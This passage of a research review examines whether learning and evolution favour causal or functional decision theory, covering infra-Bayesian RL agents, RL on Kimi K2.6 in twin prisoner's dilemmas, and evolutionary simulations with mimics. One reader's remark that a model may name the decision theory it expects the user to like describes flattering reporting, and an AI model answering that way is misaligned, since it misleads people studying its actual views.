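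A learner can avoid this problem by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues note that learners in earlier studies usually did this and came to prefer the best policy among those they considered.

### An agent that already knows the predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to decide when there is no good basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent calculates what each policy would earn on average under the worst of these possibilities and picks the policy with the highest result.

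In the simulated version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box can hold $10, so one-boxing pays more if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent can also choose at random between the two options, in which case the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. The agent consistently chose the better policy at accuracies both above and below 0.55. The same method also found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

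But in Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that an agent can find the winning rule by comparing policies if it already knows how the predictor responds, but not that it could discover the rule from experience.

The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a separate game without a predictor. It chose between two slot machines, and in "risky" worlds the machine that paid out more often also occasionally cost the player 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent suffered this loss in 4% of runs. An ordinary Bayesian agent did equally well if it started with the correct probability of a risky world, but suffered the loss in 65% of runs if it started out believing that only 1% were risky. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared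 with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability.

### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tests whether rewards can change a language model's opinions about decision theory as well as its choices. The researchers wrote 32 prompts in which the model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against another copy of itself, for example as two market traders setting prices. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 (or 10 in some prompts) and the other loses 1.

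For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose that a share *c* of a large group cooperates and the lone defector's prize is 2. A cooperator averages *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1, and a defector averages 2*c*. Defectors always average one point more, so training favours them. But the group's average is *c*, so everyone's score falls as defection spreads. At 90% cooperation, a cooperator averages 0.8, a defector averages 1.8, and the group averages 0.9, compared with 0 when everyone defects.

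After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On a set of 130 questions that classify a model's answers as agreeing with CDT, EDT, both or neither, 24 answers changed from EDT only to CDT only, and two changed the other way. Only three of the 24 concerned Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, so the effect spread well beyond the game used in training.

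When one reader took the falling average as a sign that the training algorithm was badly broken, others replied that standard reinforcement learning lowers the average in such games because it improves the model's results against opponents whose behaviour stays the same. The trained Kimi would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. Scoring answers against the group's average doesn't cause the fall either, because it reduces random variation in training without changing the average direction.

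The researchers chose a simple game to produce the effect cheaply, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on such obvious Prisoner's Dilemmas, although more general training with several agents might have a similar effect. When they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each named FDT all 100 times. One of the developers of the question set takes the current models' answers as a sign that companies aren't yet doing much training of the relevant kind. Another reader doubts that the answers reveal real preferences, since a model may name the theory it expects the user to like.

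Rewarding each copy with the pair's total score could favour cooperation, because cooperating would always add 1 to that total when the lone defector's prize is 2. Developers could also compare slightly different versions of the model by having each version play against its own copies. A version more inclined to cooperate would then meet more cooperative opponents.

### Selection between whole agents

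When a learner explores, it changes its action while the predictor's expectation stays the same. In biological evolution, by contrast, a mutant is born with a different policy, and the predictor can respond to that policy, which affects how well the mutant does.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated evolution using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In a population of 3,000 agents, half initially followed CDT and half FDT. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. Agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce, those that earned less were more likely to die, and a few changed type at random. FDT took over within 100 generations. Even when every agent started with CDT, FDT took over within 200 generations.

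Topper also simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with 10,000 agents. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population started with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, FDT agents, and CDT agents, who always defect. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate only if the signal identified another FDT agent.

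| Type | Expected score in the first generation |
|---|---|
| FDT | 6.8 |
| CDT | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.1 |

FDT eventually took over. Signals that were right about 65% of the time were enough for it to win. At 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. FDT also won when CDT agents started with a large majority, but only with mutation. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent, because FDT agents met each other too rarely to benefit from cooperating.

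These results depend on signals that agents can't fake. Topper's population contained no mimics, which would give off the same signals as an FDT agent but always defect. Against FDT agents following the rule above, a mimic would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. FDT agents average only 6.7 against each other, so mimics would spread.

### Consciences, tastes and mimics

Evolution can also produce the winning behaviour by changing what agents want. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) pioneered this approach, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines reproductive success, and reproductive success determines which preferences spread.

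An agent with an unselfish preference passes up some material gains. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), such a preference can still spread if it makes opponents treat the agent better. The economist Robert Frank (1987) applied this idea to conscience, as *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) recounts. In his model, a conscience commits its owner to being honest, and others can partly detect who has one. If breaking a promise would make the hitchhiker feel worse than losing $1,000, paying is the best choice even after reaching town. A driver who can see this will offer a ride. The hitchhiker doesn't need FDT, because a CDT agent with this conscience would also pay.

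How visible a player's preferences must be depends on the game. In the demand game, the player who dislikes unequal splits refuses a demand of $9 but accepts one of $8. Suppose opponents notice this preference with probability *v*. They demand $8 when they notice it and $9 when they don't, so the player averages 2*v* dollars. Someone who cares only about money always gets $1, so disliking unequal splits earns more only if opponents notice it more than half the time.

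In Albert and Heiner's *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001), predictors meet players at random and can observe their types. Some players consider their own predictability and take one box, while others ignore it and take both. Evolution can favour one-boxers in such models because the predictors can tell them apart from two-boxers.

Critics object that real preferences are harder to observe. According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), Samuelson complained in 2001 that the approach's new results always relied on perfectly observable preferences. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes the danger of mimics, who appear cooperative but cheat cooperators, a problem Frank also recognized. If mimicry is easy, a visible conscience loses its value, so whether honesty survives depends on how the abilities to deceive and to detect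 deception evolve together.

Cooperation can also spread without agents reading each other, if similar agents tend to meet. In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the opponent's by 6. Suppose agents meet their own type with probability *s* and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators then earn 6*s* − 3 more than defectors on average, so they spread if *s* is above one-half. They don't have to recognize each other, but something else must bring them together, such as living near relatives.

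### Does selection favour a decision theory?

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that there is no clear selection pressure towards non-causal decision theories such as EDT and FDT. A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor can commit to one-boxing beforehand for purely causal reasons, because the commitment changes what the predictor sees, and get the same million. DiGiovanni also cites Bell and colleagues' theorem as evidence that some forms of learning select for behaviour like CDT's.

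A reader answered with *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it expects that the player would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a CDT agent would commit to paying, because committing earns $4,950 on average. The reader argued that CDT agents must therefore either commit to acting like followers of logical decision theories in all such situations, or earn less than those followers.

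DiGiovanni replied that a commitment made for causal reasons covers only the cases in which it can influence someone. An agent that has had no chance to commit and first hears about the game after the coin lands heads would lose $100 by paying, so selection would work against agents that pay. In DiGiovanni's view, selection favours agents that others treat well after observing them, but not agents that also pay when paying would have helped only if someone had observed them earlier.

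This reply is weaker if the predictor observed the agent before it could make a commitment. In retro blackmail, for example, a CDT agent can't change the forecast by committing later, but an agent whose original code would refuse gets a better forecast from the start. Evolution can produce the same advantage, because an agent inherits its policy before it makes any choices. If accurate predictors regularly read inherited policies and play counterfactual mugging with each generation, families of payers will average nearly $4,950 a game, while families that refuse will get almost nothing. Some payers will lose $100 in their only game, but their relatives' winnings can more than cover the loss.

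Even then, selection would favour agents that pay, whether or not they use FDT. An agent that paid by instinct would do just as well, and so would a CDT agent that hated refusing more than it hated losing $100. Topper's simulation with transparent boxes included only CDT and FDT agents, so it did not test either of these alternatives. FDT would have an advantage over a simple instinct if agents faced many kinds of predictor, some that rewarded the instinct and others that exploited it.
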